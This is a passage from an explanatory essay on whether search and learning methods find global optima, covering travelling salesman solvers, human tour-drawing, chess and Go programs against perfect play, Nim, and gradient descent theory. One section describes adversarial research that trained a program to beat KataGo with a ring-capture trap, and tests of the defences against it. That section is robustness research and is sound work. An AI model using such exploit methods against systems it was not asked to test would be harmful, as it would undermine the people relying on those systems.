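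On larger instances the solution usually still contains fractions. The program then looks for another rule that every tour obeys and the fractional solution breaks, adds it, and solves again. When new rules stop raising the bound by much, the program branches. For example, it may split the remaining tours into those that use a certain link and those that do not, and compute a bound for each part. It discards any part whose bound shows that it contains no tour better than the best found so far. Combining added rules with branching is called branch and cut. Once the program has discarded every part, the rules and branches together form a certificate of optimality.

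George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson solved a 49-city instance this way in 1954, with a proof short enough to check by hand. Applegate, Bixby and colleagues solved a 13,509-city instance in 1998. Their paper, *On the solution of traveling salesman problems*, described linear programming as still the only known tool for solving instances of more than several hundred cities. The University of Waterloo's list of records shows the largest solved instance growing from 318 cities in 1980 to 2,392 in 1987 and 85,900 in 2006.

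### The largest proven tours

The 85,900-city instance comes from a chip-design application at Bell Laboratories, according to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* page. Concorde, the program that solved it, implements branch and cut. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) reports that the computation took more than 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines. The shortest tour is 142,382,641 units long. LKH had already found a tour of that length, so the proof only required raising the lower bound to match it.

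Because few people could repeat such a computation, Applegate and colleagues published a certificate. It contains the tour, 18,312 rules, the branches, and the weights for the same kind of accounting as in the six-city example. Before any branching, the rules give a lower bound of about 142,381,678, within 0.0007 per cent of the tour's length. The branches close the remaining gap by raising the bound in every part above 142,382,640. All distances are whole numbers, so no tour can be shorter than 142,382,641.

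Checking the certificate took about 569 hours on one processor, roughly one two-thousandth of the time it took to find it. Nearly all of that time went on verifying 826 unusual rules. The checking program has 6,646 lines of code and does not rely on a linear programming solver, which might make rounding errors. Most complexity theorists doubt that every instance has a short certificate.

A more recent computation shows how much easier it can be to find an optimal tour than to prove that it is optimal. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* page describes a tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea, using road-map data. Helsgaun received the data on 10 December 2024 and within an hour found a tour that was later shown to be 0.09 per cent longer than the optimum. The next day he found one of length 15,386,177, and three independent runs soon reached the same length, which made the researchers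 confident that it was very close to optimal. Proving that it was optimal took about two more months, and the whole computation used roughly 44 years of processor time.

The proof needed only 2,121 parts in its search tree. An earlier tour of 49,687 British pubs had far fewer stops, but its proof needed 557,271 parts and about 250 years of processor time. The researchers had changed their method to keep the tree small, but they say they may have been lucky with this instance and cannot run enough trials to find out.

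Nobody has proved a tour optimal for the World Tour, a challenge instance of 1,904,711 populated places and a few Antarctic research bases. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* page, updated in October 2025, lists the best known tour as 7,515,755,912 metres long. Yuichi Nagata found it on 17 October 2025 by adding the previous record tour to the population of a genetic algorithm, which combines parts of good tours into new ones. The new tour is 44 metres shorter than the previous record. The best lower bound, 7,512,218,268 metres, dates from 2007, so the best known tour is at most 0.0471 per cent, or about 3,500 kilometres, longer than the optimum.

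The true gap may be much smaller, or even zero, because the bound could be well below the optimal length. Slow progress on the tour is poor evidence that it is nearly optimal. Between October 2011 and June 2020 the record fell by only 7,604 metres, but in February 2021 two new tours reduced it by another 14,628 metres within a few days.

### Typical instances and contrived ones

On instances with random points, Concorde does far better than the worst-case theory requires of anyone. *Solving the Clustered Traveling Salesman Problem via TSP methods* (2020) cites measurements by Holger Hoos and Thomas Stützle, who found that the program's median running time grows as about

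0.21 × 1.24^√n.

Because of the square root, going from 1,000 to 4,000 cities multiplies the median time given by this formula by only about 900. For the Held–Karp method, the same change would multiply the number of steps by a number with more than 900 digits. The formula was fitted to random points, so it may not hold for other kinds of instance.

Hougardy and Zhong built instances that Concorde solves very slowly. They placed points evenly along the sides of an equilateral triangle and along the lines from its corners to its centre. With about 200 points, Concorde needed several days, more than a million times as long as for standard test instances of similar size. The difficulty comes from the lower bound. With only the two rules used in the six-city example, the bound on large members of this family approaches three-quarters of the length of the best tour, which leaves a large gap for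 the program to close before it can prove that tour optimal.

Small changes to an instance can affect solving time as much as its size does. *Lower Bounds on the Integrality Ratio of the Subtour LP* (2021) describes instances whose points lie on three lines. Concorde solves one such instance in less than a second, but takes more than 1,000 seconds after a slight change in how the points are distributed among the lines. In the hardest family of these instances, the solving time more than doubles with every three points added.

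The same program can solve an 85,900-city instance from the chip industry and struggle with a 200-city instance that two mathematicians designed to be hard for it. The chip instance took far longer in total, but it had more than 400 times as many cities. Random and industrial instances are a better guide to everyday problems, while contrived instances are a better guide to problems that an adversary chooses.

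### How well people do

Psychologists have tested people on the same problem, usually with dots on a page or screen. *A model of human performance on the travelling salesperson problem* (MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle, 2000) summarises two experiments that MacGregor and Ormerod published in 1996. In the first, 45 participants drew tours through 10 points, and in the second, 20 participants drew tours through 20 points. Participants in both had at most five minutes for each problem. The average tour was 3.8 per cent longer than the optimum with 10 points and 6.3 per cent longer with 20.

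At least one participant drew the optimal tour on each of six new 10-point problems, but on the 20-point problems the best tour for each problem was on average 1.5 per cent too long. Always going to the nearest unvisited point gave tours that averaged 6.0 per cent above the optimum on the 10-point problems and 11.5 per cent above it on the 20-point problems. Participants drew crossing lines, which make a tour longer than necessary, in only 11 of 455 tours.

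*Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems* (Dry, Lee and colleagues, 2006) tested 40 participants on one problem at each of twelve sizes, from 10 to 120 points, with no time limit. The average excess of their tours over the optimal length rose with the number of points and levelled off at about 11 per cent beyond 70 points. The study estimated the optimal length by simulated annealing, so the true excess may be slightly larger.

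The time people took grew almost in proportion to the number of points, at about 1.7 seconds per point. With 120 points, the number of possible tours has 197 digits, so the participants can have searched only a tiny fraction of them. They seem to have built one good tour from the shape the points formed.

There are at least two accounts of how people find short tours. MacGregor and colleagues propose that people use the outline of the pattern as a guide and work in the interior points as they go round. On a 48-point problem, a simple program based on this idea produced tours with an average length of 602, compared with 606 for 103 human tours. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Human Cognition for Solving the Travelling Salesperson Problem* (2025) proposes that people group the points into clusters, solve each cluster and join the results. Participants marked clusters and drew tours on the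 same patterns, and in 52 per cent of trials the tour followed the person's own clusters perfectly. Neither account involves anything like a proof that the finished tour is the shortest.

Acuña and Parada (2010), in *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space*, found that people improved significantly when they repeated a problem and received feedback. But after too many trials, they became worse at telling good links from bad ones, as if they had run out of ideas.

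One experiment suggests that general intelligence does not explain these results. Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod (2006), in *Optimizing and "Pessimizing"*, asked people to find the longest tour as well as the shortest. If general spatial reasoning explained their skill, they should have been about equally good at both. They were significantly worse at finding long tours, and did worse than a simple rule of going to the furthest point each time. Chronicle and colleagues take this as support for a specific, inborn ability to find short routes.

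### A double dissociation

Psychologists call it a double dissociation when one subject has ability A without B, and another has B without A. The pattern is evidence that neither ability depends on the other. Here, Concorde can prove that a tour of tens of thousands of cities is globally optimal but can do little else. People can learn almost any subject, yet the average person misses the best tour through 20 points. Even someone who draws the best tour can't tell by looking, because recognising an optimum also requires a lower bound on tour length. Participants in the experiment by Dry and colleagues knew how close they had come only from computer feedback, which was based on an estimate of the optimum.

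The participants worked by eye, which weakens the comparison. A patient person with a pencil could follow the Held–Karp method on ten cities, and Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson proved a 49-city tour optimal with little more than that. Intelligence can therefore reach a global optimum by discovering a method that guarantees one. But the guarantee comes from the method, which a machine without any understanding can follow just as well. Intelligence also does not remove the method's limits, such as the growth in the number of steps as cities are added.

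Concorde also depends partly on human intelligence. Mathematicians spent decades finding the rules it uses, and on the Korean instance the researchers changed strategy during the run, switching between adding rules and branching as the gap narrowed. Smaller instances don't need this help. For a tour of 2,141 stops in Daejeon, the researchers could start the program with its default settings and wait. A program can therefore prove optimality without general intelligence at that scale, but the record computations also required a team of experts.

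The mathematicians Hougardy and Zhong used geometry to prove what the optimal tour looks like for every instance, however large, in a slightly modified version of their family of triangles. Concorde has to build a separate proof for each instance, but they found a pattern that covers them all. Their argument depends on the regular spacing of the points, so it would not help with 200 points scattered at random, which Concorde can usually solve in seconds.

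## Chess and Go programs that beat every human

Unlike the length of a tour, the quality of a move in a game depends on an opponent's replies. Each move still has a score, which is the result (a win, a draw or a loss) if neither player makes a mistake afterwards. Perfect play means always picking a move with the highest score, and it is the global optimum of a game. Chess and Go programs are far stronger than any human in normal play. Researchers have worked out perfect play for some chess positions and several simpler games, so it is possible to measure how far a superhuman player is from the optimum in those cases.

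### Where perfect play is known

The usual way to work out perfect play is to go backward from finished positions, whose results the rules determine. An earlier position is a win for the player to move if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a won position. Repeating this step labels earlier and earlier positions, and any that never receive a label are draws.

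In chess, the resulting list is called an endgame tablebase. Tablebases now cover every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) contrasts them with ordinary chess programs, which play strong moves in any position but usually can't guarantee that those moves are optimal. A tablebase plays perfectly by looking up the answer, but only in the positions it contains.

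A game is weakly solved when a known strategy guarantees the best possible result from the starting position, and strongly solved when the best move is known in every position that can arise. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced that they had weakly solved checkers, which is a draw with perfect play. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, but their proof took only about 10^14 calculations, because one good reply is enough to refute a bad move. Even so, the proof came 18 years after the work began. Schaeffer's program Chinook had won the world championship between humans and machines in 1994, so superhuman play came 13 years before the proof.

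In a 2023 preprint, Hiroki Takizawa claimed to have weakly solved Othello, which has about 10^28 positions, and to have shown that it too is a draw. He announced the result before peer review, and it depends on a very large computation, so it is safer to treat it as a claim until others have checked the computation.

Nobody has solved chess, or Go on the full-sized board, even weakly, but match results prove indirectly that the best chess programs make mistakes. Developers compare programs by playing two games from the same opening, swapping sides for the second. A perfect player could never lose such a pair, because any disadvantage the opening gave it in one game would be its advantage in the other. According to its announcement, the 2026 version of Stockfish, a leading chess program, wins four times as many pairs as it loses against the previous version. Both versions therefore lost some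 pairs, so neither plays perfectly, although both are stronger than any human.

### How a program chooses a move

Many modern programs follow the design of AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind trained to play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by having it play against itself. A neural network takes a position as input and outputs a policy and a value. The policy gives each legal move a probability of being the best one, and the value estimates who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

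The program then runs a tree search, which explores possible continuations one simulation at a time. Each simulation follows moves from the current position until it reaches a position the search has not yet seen, and the network estimates that position's value. At each step along the way, the simulation takes the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average value of the positions already reached through that move, and P is the move's probability according to the policy. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number that took this move, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well so far, and the second favours moves that have a high probability under the policy and that the search has rarely tried. After the last simulation, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

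This method can miss the best move if the policy gives it a low probability. Suppose c is 1, the leading move has an average value of 0.5, and the best move has a probability of 0.001 and a starting value of 0. The search will not try the best move until 0.001 × √N exceeds 0.5, which takes about 250,000 simulations. If the move's strength only becomes clear several moves later, the first estimate may be poor, say −0.5, and the search will then not try it again until about 4 million simulations. The search eventually tries every move more and more times, but this guarantee, like the one for simulated annealing, is of little use to a program that has to move within a minute.

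The same selectivity makes the design powerful. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million, yet won their 100-game match without losing a game.

But selective search can also miss forced wins. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, describe a game in which Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, missed a forced checkmate in five moves. It still could not find the mate after examining more than a million positions. They note that a traditional chess program would typically find such a mate almost instantly. *Chess AI* (2021) examines a puzzle in which Leela failed to find a forced mate after searching 60 million positions, 92.5 per cent of which followed from one wrong move.

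### Leela Chess Zero against the tablebases

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) measured how often Leela makes mistakes by comparing it with tablebases for chess endgames of three and four pieces. They tested every distinct legal position in which the choice of move could change the result, about 20.7 million positions in nine types of endgame. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, but not if it only won more slowly than necessary.

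They used an early network, which had received only 60 updates from a random start, and the strongest network of the same series up to May 2021. Each played with the policy alone and then with 400 simulations per move. Adding up the mistakes in all nine endgames gives these totals:

| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 2,062,448 (10 per cent) | 171,949 (0.8 per cent) |
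| Strong | 47,586 (0.2 per cent) | 714 (0.003 per cent) |

The strong network with search made about one mistake in 29,000 positions, and none in positions with three pieces. More search usually reduced the errors further. When each side had a king and a pawn, the error rate in winning positions fell from 0.010 per cent with 400 simulations to 0.0015 per cent with 1,600.

The policy did worst on rare kinds of position. With king and queen against king and rook, for example, only 3.4 per cent of positions are draws. Without search, the policy chose a losing move in about 2 per cent of those draws, compared with an error rate of about 0.15 per cent in winning positions. Search corrected every mistake whose consequences appeared within a few moves, leaving only those that took many moves to show.

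Search occasionally made the program's choice of move worse. In one position the policy preferred the winning move, but the value estimates were wrong, so the program played a drawing move with any search up to 1,600 simulations. It switched to the winning move at about 2,700. In another position it needed about 12,000 simulations to find the right move. Haque and colleagues found that a long enough search overcame such errors in the endgames they analysed.

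These results support the practical claim for small endgames. They are not reliable evidence about the rest of chess, because a game starts with 32 pieces and no tablebase covers the middlegame.

### A children's game with a simple solution

Nim is much simpler than chess. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

In 1901 the mathematician Charles Bouton published a rule for perfect play in Nim. A player writes the heap sizes in binary and moves so that every column has an even number of 1s. Any reply changes a single heap, so it makes at least one column odd. The player can then always make every column even again. For example, heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0101 and 1001 in binary. Removing 7 counters from the last heap turns 1001 into 0010, which is the only move that makes all four columns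 even.

Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The value network learned to tell winning positions from losing ones with about 90 per cent accuracy for five heaps and just over 60 per cent for six. For seven heaps its accuracy stayed near 50 per cent, no better than guessing, and the policy was barely better than choosing moves at random.

One test position had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 counters. The policy gave a 97.4 per cent probability to removing 8 counters from the largest heap, which loses. In more than 4 million simulations, the search tried the winning move only about nine times. The five-heap game has 3,840 positions, so a computer could find perfect play for all of them in well under a second by working backwards from the empty board.

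Search did correct the policy's errors in other positions. In one six-heap position, the four moves the policy rated highest all lost, but search had converged on the winning move by 65,536 simulations. But from the seven-heap starting position, at least two of the three winning moves each received less than 2 per cent of the 4 million simulations, the share that an even split among the 49 legal moves would have given them.

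Two further experiments suggest why the program struggled. When Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a table that stored a separate entry for each five-heap position, the policy became about twice as accurate. They also changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from certain heaps, which makes taking one counter at a time the best strategy. The original kind of network learned this strategy within ten rounds of training. The likely obstacle in ordinary Nim is therefore parity, or whether a number of 1s is odd or even. A single counter can change the parity, so positions that look alike may have opposite results.

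The experiment does not rule out a learning program that could master Nim. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that they did not try every network design or setting, and their network was sensitive to the order of the heaps, which doesn't matter in the game. According to *NIM*, a web demonstration of related work by Riis, a network that is also given the previous position can learn to restore the even columns. When the journal *Machine Learning* published the original study in 2026, Riis said in Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* that such a system can become "competitive while missing optimal moves across many positions".

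### An attack on a superhuman Go program

The researchers chose the positions in chess endgames and Nim, but in Go an opponent can steer the game towards positions where a program is weak. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to do this to KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

The adversary started from a random network and trained by playing against fixed copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Its search used KataGo's network to predict replies, but it could not read the network's weights.

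The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to end the game too early. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a simple rule and trained a second adversary, using about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. This adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which they estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

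In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

Even human amateurs could beat the adversary at Go. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its trap by studying its games, then used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving the program nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since used the trap against several other leading programs.

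### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the trap was already under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the repaired KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move.

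Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's continued training on examples of the trap. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary learned to beat the new KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a transformer, which can compare distant parts directly. They trained a new adversary against each defended program. The table shows the results, with one figure from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research.

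| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | *Beyond the Board* |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
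| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

All the adversaries in the table used some version of the ring. The variations looked minor to humans, who could defend against each of them about equally well, but a program that had learned to handle one often failed against the next. Another adversary exploited a different weakness and got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. This adversary won 91 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 simulations, but did much worse against deeper search.

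The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round version with 512 simulations, but only 4 per cent with 4,096. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network combining convolutional and transformer layers significantly reduced the original attack's average success rate, which had been about 70 per cent. A test against a newly trained adversary would be stronger evidence that the weakness was fixed, since KataGo's own defence worked well until the adversary adapted.

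After the first attack, a commenter on the online discussion *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* suggested that KataGo might have one or two faults that further training could remove, or that there might always be another exploit, however many the developers fixed. Three failed defences make the second possibility more plausible, but they don't establish it. Tseng and colleagues think training against a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might still succeed.

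### Rare mistakes and deeper search

In these programs' defense, much of the evidence suggests that their failures are rare in normal play and that more search reduces them. Leela's error rate in small endgames was tiny, and Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited the weaknesses they found in KataGo, though many people had used it for years.

More search was a less reliable remedy in Go. Giving the 2022 version of KataGo about 2,400 times as many simulations reduced the adversary's win rate only from 97 to 72 per cent. The 72 per cent figure is imprecise because it comes from just 50 games. At that setting, KataGo would need more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The December 2023 version benefited considerably more from extra search, but a later adversary still won more than half its games against the stronger May 2024 version at the higher setting.

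How often a program makes a mistake also depends on who chooses the positions. Ordinary opponents almost never set the ring trap, but an opponent who knows about it can set it in every game. Hougardy and Zhong similarly designed travelling salesman instances to be hard for Concorde. The practical claim may still be roughly right for a program that faces only ordinary opponents. It fails when opponents look for the program's weaknesses, because the positions the program meets in practice are then the ones it handles worst.

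A single counterexample refutes a universal claim, so Leela's 714 mistakes are enough to show that superhuman strength does not imply perfect play. These programs are narrow, and a more general intelligence might work out Bouton's rule for itself or recognise the trap after losing to it once. The experiments do not test that possibility. KataGo could not learn from one game to the next, and Tseng and colleagues suggest future work on defences that update a program during use.

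The Go results also count against the relative claim, because an efficient agent never makes a choice that the observer could improve on. When KataGo's ring is in danger, even a novice who has been told about the trap can find a better move than KataGo does. It doesn't matter that a computer discovered the trap, because efficiency concerns the choice of move in a given position. KataGo is therefore not efficient relative to amateurs across all of Go, although it beats the best professionals in normal play. Tseng and colleagues found that an opponent could also make every defended program they tested commit losing blunders that a human would avoid.

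## Training neural networks by gradient descent

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training it means searching for weights that make its outputs match a set of examples. The search space is the set of all possible weights, and the objective function is the training loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. The usual method is gradient descent, the downhill search that stopped near x = 0.93 in the first example, but here it adjusts millions or billions of weights at every step.

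Gradient descent can stop at a poor local optimum, as that example showed. But in practice it often reduces the training loss almost to zero, even though the problem is NP-hard in the worst case. This is some of the best evidence for the practical claim.

### A three-node network that is hard to train

Blum and Rivest's *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, from the late 1980s, studied a network in which n binary inputs feed two hidden nodes, which feed one output node. Each node fires if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights and thresholds fit all of a given list of about n examples. This means that the problem is NP-hard and that a proposed solution is quick to check.

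Their proof turns a known hard problem into a training set. The problem is to divide items into two sets so that no group on a given list is entirely in one set. With items 1, 2 and 3 and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the answer is {1, 3} and {2}. Each item becomes an input with a 1 in that item's position and 0s elsewhere, and the network must reject these inputs (100, 010 and 001). Each group becomes an input with 1s in the positions of its items, and the network must accept these inputs (110 and 011) as well as 000.

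Suppose the output node fires only when both hidden nodes fire. Then at least one hidden node must be silent on each single-item input. The items that silence the first node form one set, and the items that silence the second form the other. A node that fires on 000 but is silent on 100 and 010 must also be silent on 110, because the two negative weights add up. The network would then wrongly reject 110, so no group can lie entirely inside one set. Weights that fit the examples therefore exist only if the items can be divided this way, and any such division gives weights that fit. Here the first node can use the weights −1, 3 and −1 and the second 3, −1 and 3, both with a threshold of −½. Six more examples, on three extra inputs, rule out every other way for the output node to combine the hidden nodes.

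Theorists have extended the result to ReLU nodes, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, and to networks with a fixed number of inputs. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) shows that finding the smallest network of a certain kind for a given job is also NP-hard, even with a single input. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) places exact training in a class that most theorists believe is harder than the NP-complete problems. But its proof uses an architecture chosen to be difficult, and the paper notes that practitioners may not need the exact optimum.

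### Why larger networks are easier to train

Blum and Rivest also showed that switching to a different network can make the same examples easy to fit. If the output node fires when exactly one hidden node fires, training is still NP-complete for inputs with three possible values. But a single node can fit any examples that this network can fit, provided it also receives the product of every pair of inputs. With 100 inputs, the single node needs about 5,000 weights instead of about 200, but linear programming can find them quickly.

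Modern networks have a similar advantage. Fitting n examples exactly imposes n equations on the weights. If there are many more weights than examples, these equations usually have infinitely many solutions, each a global minimum. Because the loss cannot be negative, any weights that reach zero loss are known to be globally optimal.

The smallest example has two weights and the output w₁ · w₂ · x. If the only training example requires an output of 1 when x is 1, the loss is

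½ (w₁w₂ − 1)².

Every point on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 is a global minimum. The slope is also zero where both weights are zero and the loss is ½. This point is a saddle, because increasing both weights together reduces the loss, while moving them in opposite directions increases it. Gradient descent that starts slightly off a saddle usually moves away from it.

At a local minimum, the loss curves upwards in every direction. If each of 100 directions were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, about one flat point in 10^30 would be a minimum. Real curvatures are not independent, so this is only a rough reason to expect saddles, which curve up in some directions and down in others. Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued in 2014 that saddles, rather than poor local minima, are the main obstacle in large networks. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*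 (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) recounts proofs that every local minimum is global in deep linear networks, which only multiply their inputs by one set of weights after another.

### What the convergence theorems assume

In 2018 two groups proved that gradient descent finds a global minimum in networks that are not linear. Du, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, assumed a squared loss, smooth nodes, random starting weights and very wide layers. Write r for the list of errors on the n training examples. One step of size η changes it to

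r_new ≈ (I − ηG) r,

where I leaves the list unchanged and the matrix G records how much an adjustment for one example affects the output for another. In a very wide network each weight barely needs to move, so G stays almost constant. If its smallest eigenvalue is λ, every step shrinks the errors by at least a factor of about 1 − ηλ. With ηλ at 0.01, about 460 steps reduce them to a hundredth.

*A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) covered ReLU nodes and the usual practice of estimating the slope from a few examples at a time. It required only that no two training inputs be identical and that the network's width exceed some fixed power of the number of examples, the number of layers and the inverse of the smallest distance between inputs.

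These widths far exceed those of any real network. For n examples and H layers, the result of Du and colleagues requires a width of roughly n⁴H² in residual networks, which add each layer's output to its input. They report that the result of Allen-Zhu and colleagues requires about n³⁰H³⁰. For the standard image dataset ImageNet, which has about a million examples, these widths would be at least 10^24 and 10^180 nodes per layer, while real layers have thousands or tens of thousands. Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds might not apply directly in practice.

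Later proofs worked for smaller networks. *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Zou and Gu, 2019) replaced size requirements as steep as n²⁴, where n is the number of training examples, with a milder one. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks* (Kawaguchi and Huang, 2019) required the number of weights to grow only in proportion to n. Some image networks already met a condition of that size, with 100 times as many weights as training images.

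Large language models usually have fewer weights than constraints, where each constraint is a token (a word or part of a word) that the model must predict from those before it. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. Zero loss would be impossible even with more weights, because the same words continue differently in different documents. Nobody knows how to compute the lowest loss such a network could reach, so nobody knows how close the trained model comes to it. The model's success is evidence that gradient descent finds very useful weights, but the theorems about networks with more weights than constraints do not establish that these weights are the best or nearly the best.

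### Poor local minima and flat saddles

Even a single ReLU node can have a poor local minimum. Suppose the node outputs max(0, w·x), and the only training example has input x = 1 and target output 1. At w = −1, the output is 0 and the loss is ½. Small changes to w leave the output at 0, so gradient descent never changes w, although w = 1 would give zero loss. Adding nodes makes getting stuck much less likely. If a network sums the outputs of ten such nodes, and each weight is equally likely to start positive or negative, all ten are stuck in only about one start in a thousand.

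Training can be hard even when there are no poor local minima. Furman and colleagues studied tree tensor networks, which extend deep linear networks to nonlinear functions. They proved that if the network can represent the target, every local minimum that satisfies a condition keeping the weights small is global. Yet some targets remain hard because the loss has saddles too flat for training to escape in a reasonable time. For one hard target with n inputs, the loss near a half-learned solution falls only as the distance moved raised to a power of at least n/2. With 20 inputs, moving a distance of 0.1 would reduce the loss by roughly 10^-10.

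### Parity functions

That hard target is parity, which was probably also the obstacle for the Nim program. The network receives d bits, and the label is 1 if a hidden subset of them contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The table shows an example with three bits and the hidden subset {1, 3}, along with the labels that three wrong guesses of the subset would give.

| Input | True label, {1, 3} | Guess {1} | Guess {1, 2} | Guess {1, 2, 3} |
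|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every wrong subset, including the empty one, is right on exactly four of the eight inputs. A guess with all but one of the bits right gets the same score as a guess with all of them wrong, so the score doesn't help a searcher until the guess is exactly right.

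A network can adjust its weights gradually instead of guessing whole subsets, but Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved that this barely helps. Write the labels as +1 and −1. With a squared loss, the slope for one weight is the average over all inputs of

(output − label) × (rate at which the output changes with that weight).

Only the label depends on the hidden subset, so all the information about the subset is in the average of label × rate. The 2^d possible parities are uncorrelated with one another. The squares of a function's correlations with all of them therefore add up to at most the average square of the function itself. If G² is the total average square of the rates over all the weights, the typical squared signal is at most

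G² / 2^d.

The bound is an eighth of G² for three bits, but about a billionth of G² for 30 bits. It holds for every architecture, so adding weights does not increase the signal. In the experiments, a network wide enough to represent any parity did no better than chance at around 30 bits.

But the problem is easy to solve with linear equations. Each example gives one equation about which bits belong to the subset, so a little over d random examples usually determine the answer. In the three-bit case, the labels of 100, 010 and 001 are enough. Solving the equations for 30 bits takes tens of thousands of elementary steps. This method works only if the labels contain no errors. Most researchers believe that parity is hard for every method when the labels contain even a little noise.

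Gradient descent does better when the subset is small. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network to find 2, 3 or 4 relevant bits among up to 30. For every configuration, there was a step size at which at least a fifth of the runs succeeded within 100,000 steps. The number of steps grew roughly as the total number of bits raised to a power proportional to the number of relevant bits, which is close to the theoretical limit for methods of this kind.

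The 2017 proof covers a subset of the bits chosen at random, but Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, prove that gradient descent with small random disturbances also fails on a fixed parity, such as that of all the bits, in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The failure concerns averaged or slightly inaccurate gradients, and *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) notes that a suitable algorithm could in principle reconstruct the parity from the gradients on individual random inputs.

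Parity is much easier to learn with intermediate answers. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the running parity is 1, 1, 0, 1, and each entry depends only on the previous entry and one new bit. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable learning bound for the parity of all the bits when a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, writes out such steps. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) presents a lower bound showing that, without these steps, methods with slightly inaccurate gradients do almost no better than guessing. However, in these results the training data supplies the steps.

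### Training loss, new data and the best policy

The convergence theorems imply that a wide enough network could fit a million examples of a 30-bit parity function perfectly, but it could still do no better than chance on the other billion inputs. Minimizing training loss is therefore a different goal from minimizing loss on new data, which is what people usually want.

A network can minimize its training loss and still do poorly on new inputs. Suppose a network has two weights and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its one training example requires an output of 2 for the input (1, 1). Gradient descent then raises or lowers both weights by the same amount, so it goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and from (2, −2) to (3, −1), both of which have zero training loss. For the new input (1, 0), the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 3, and we can't tell from the training example which is better.

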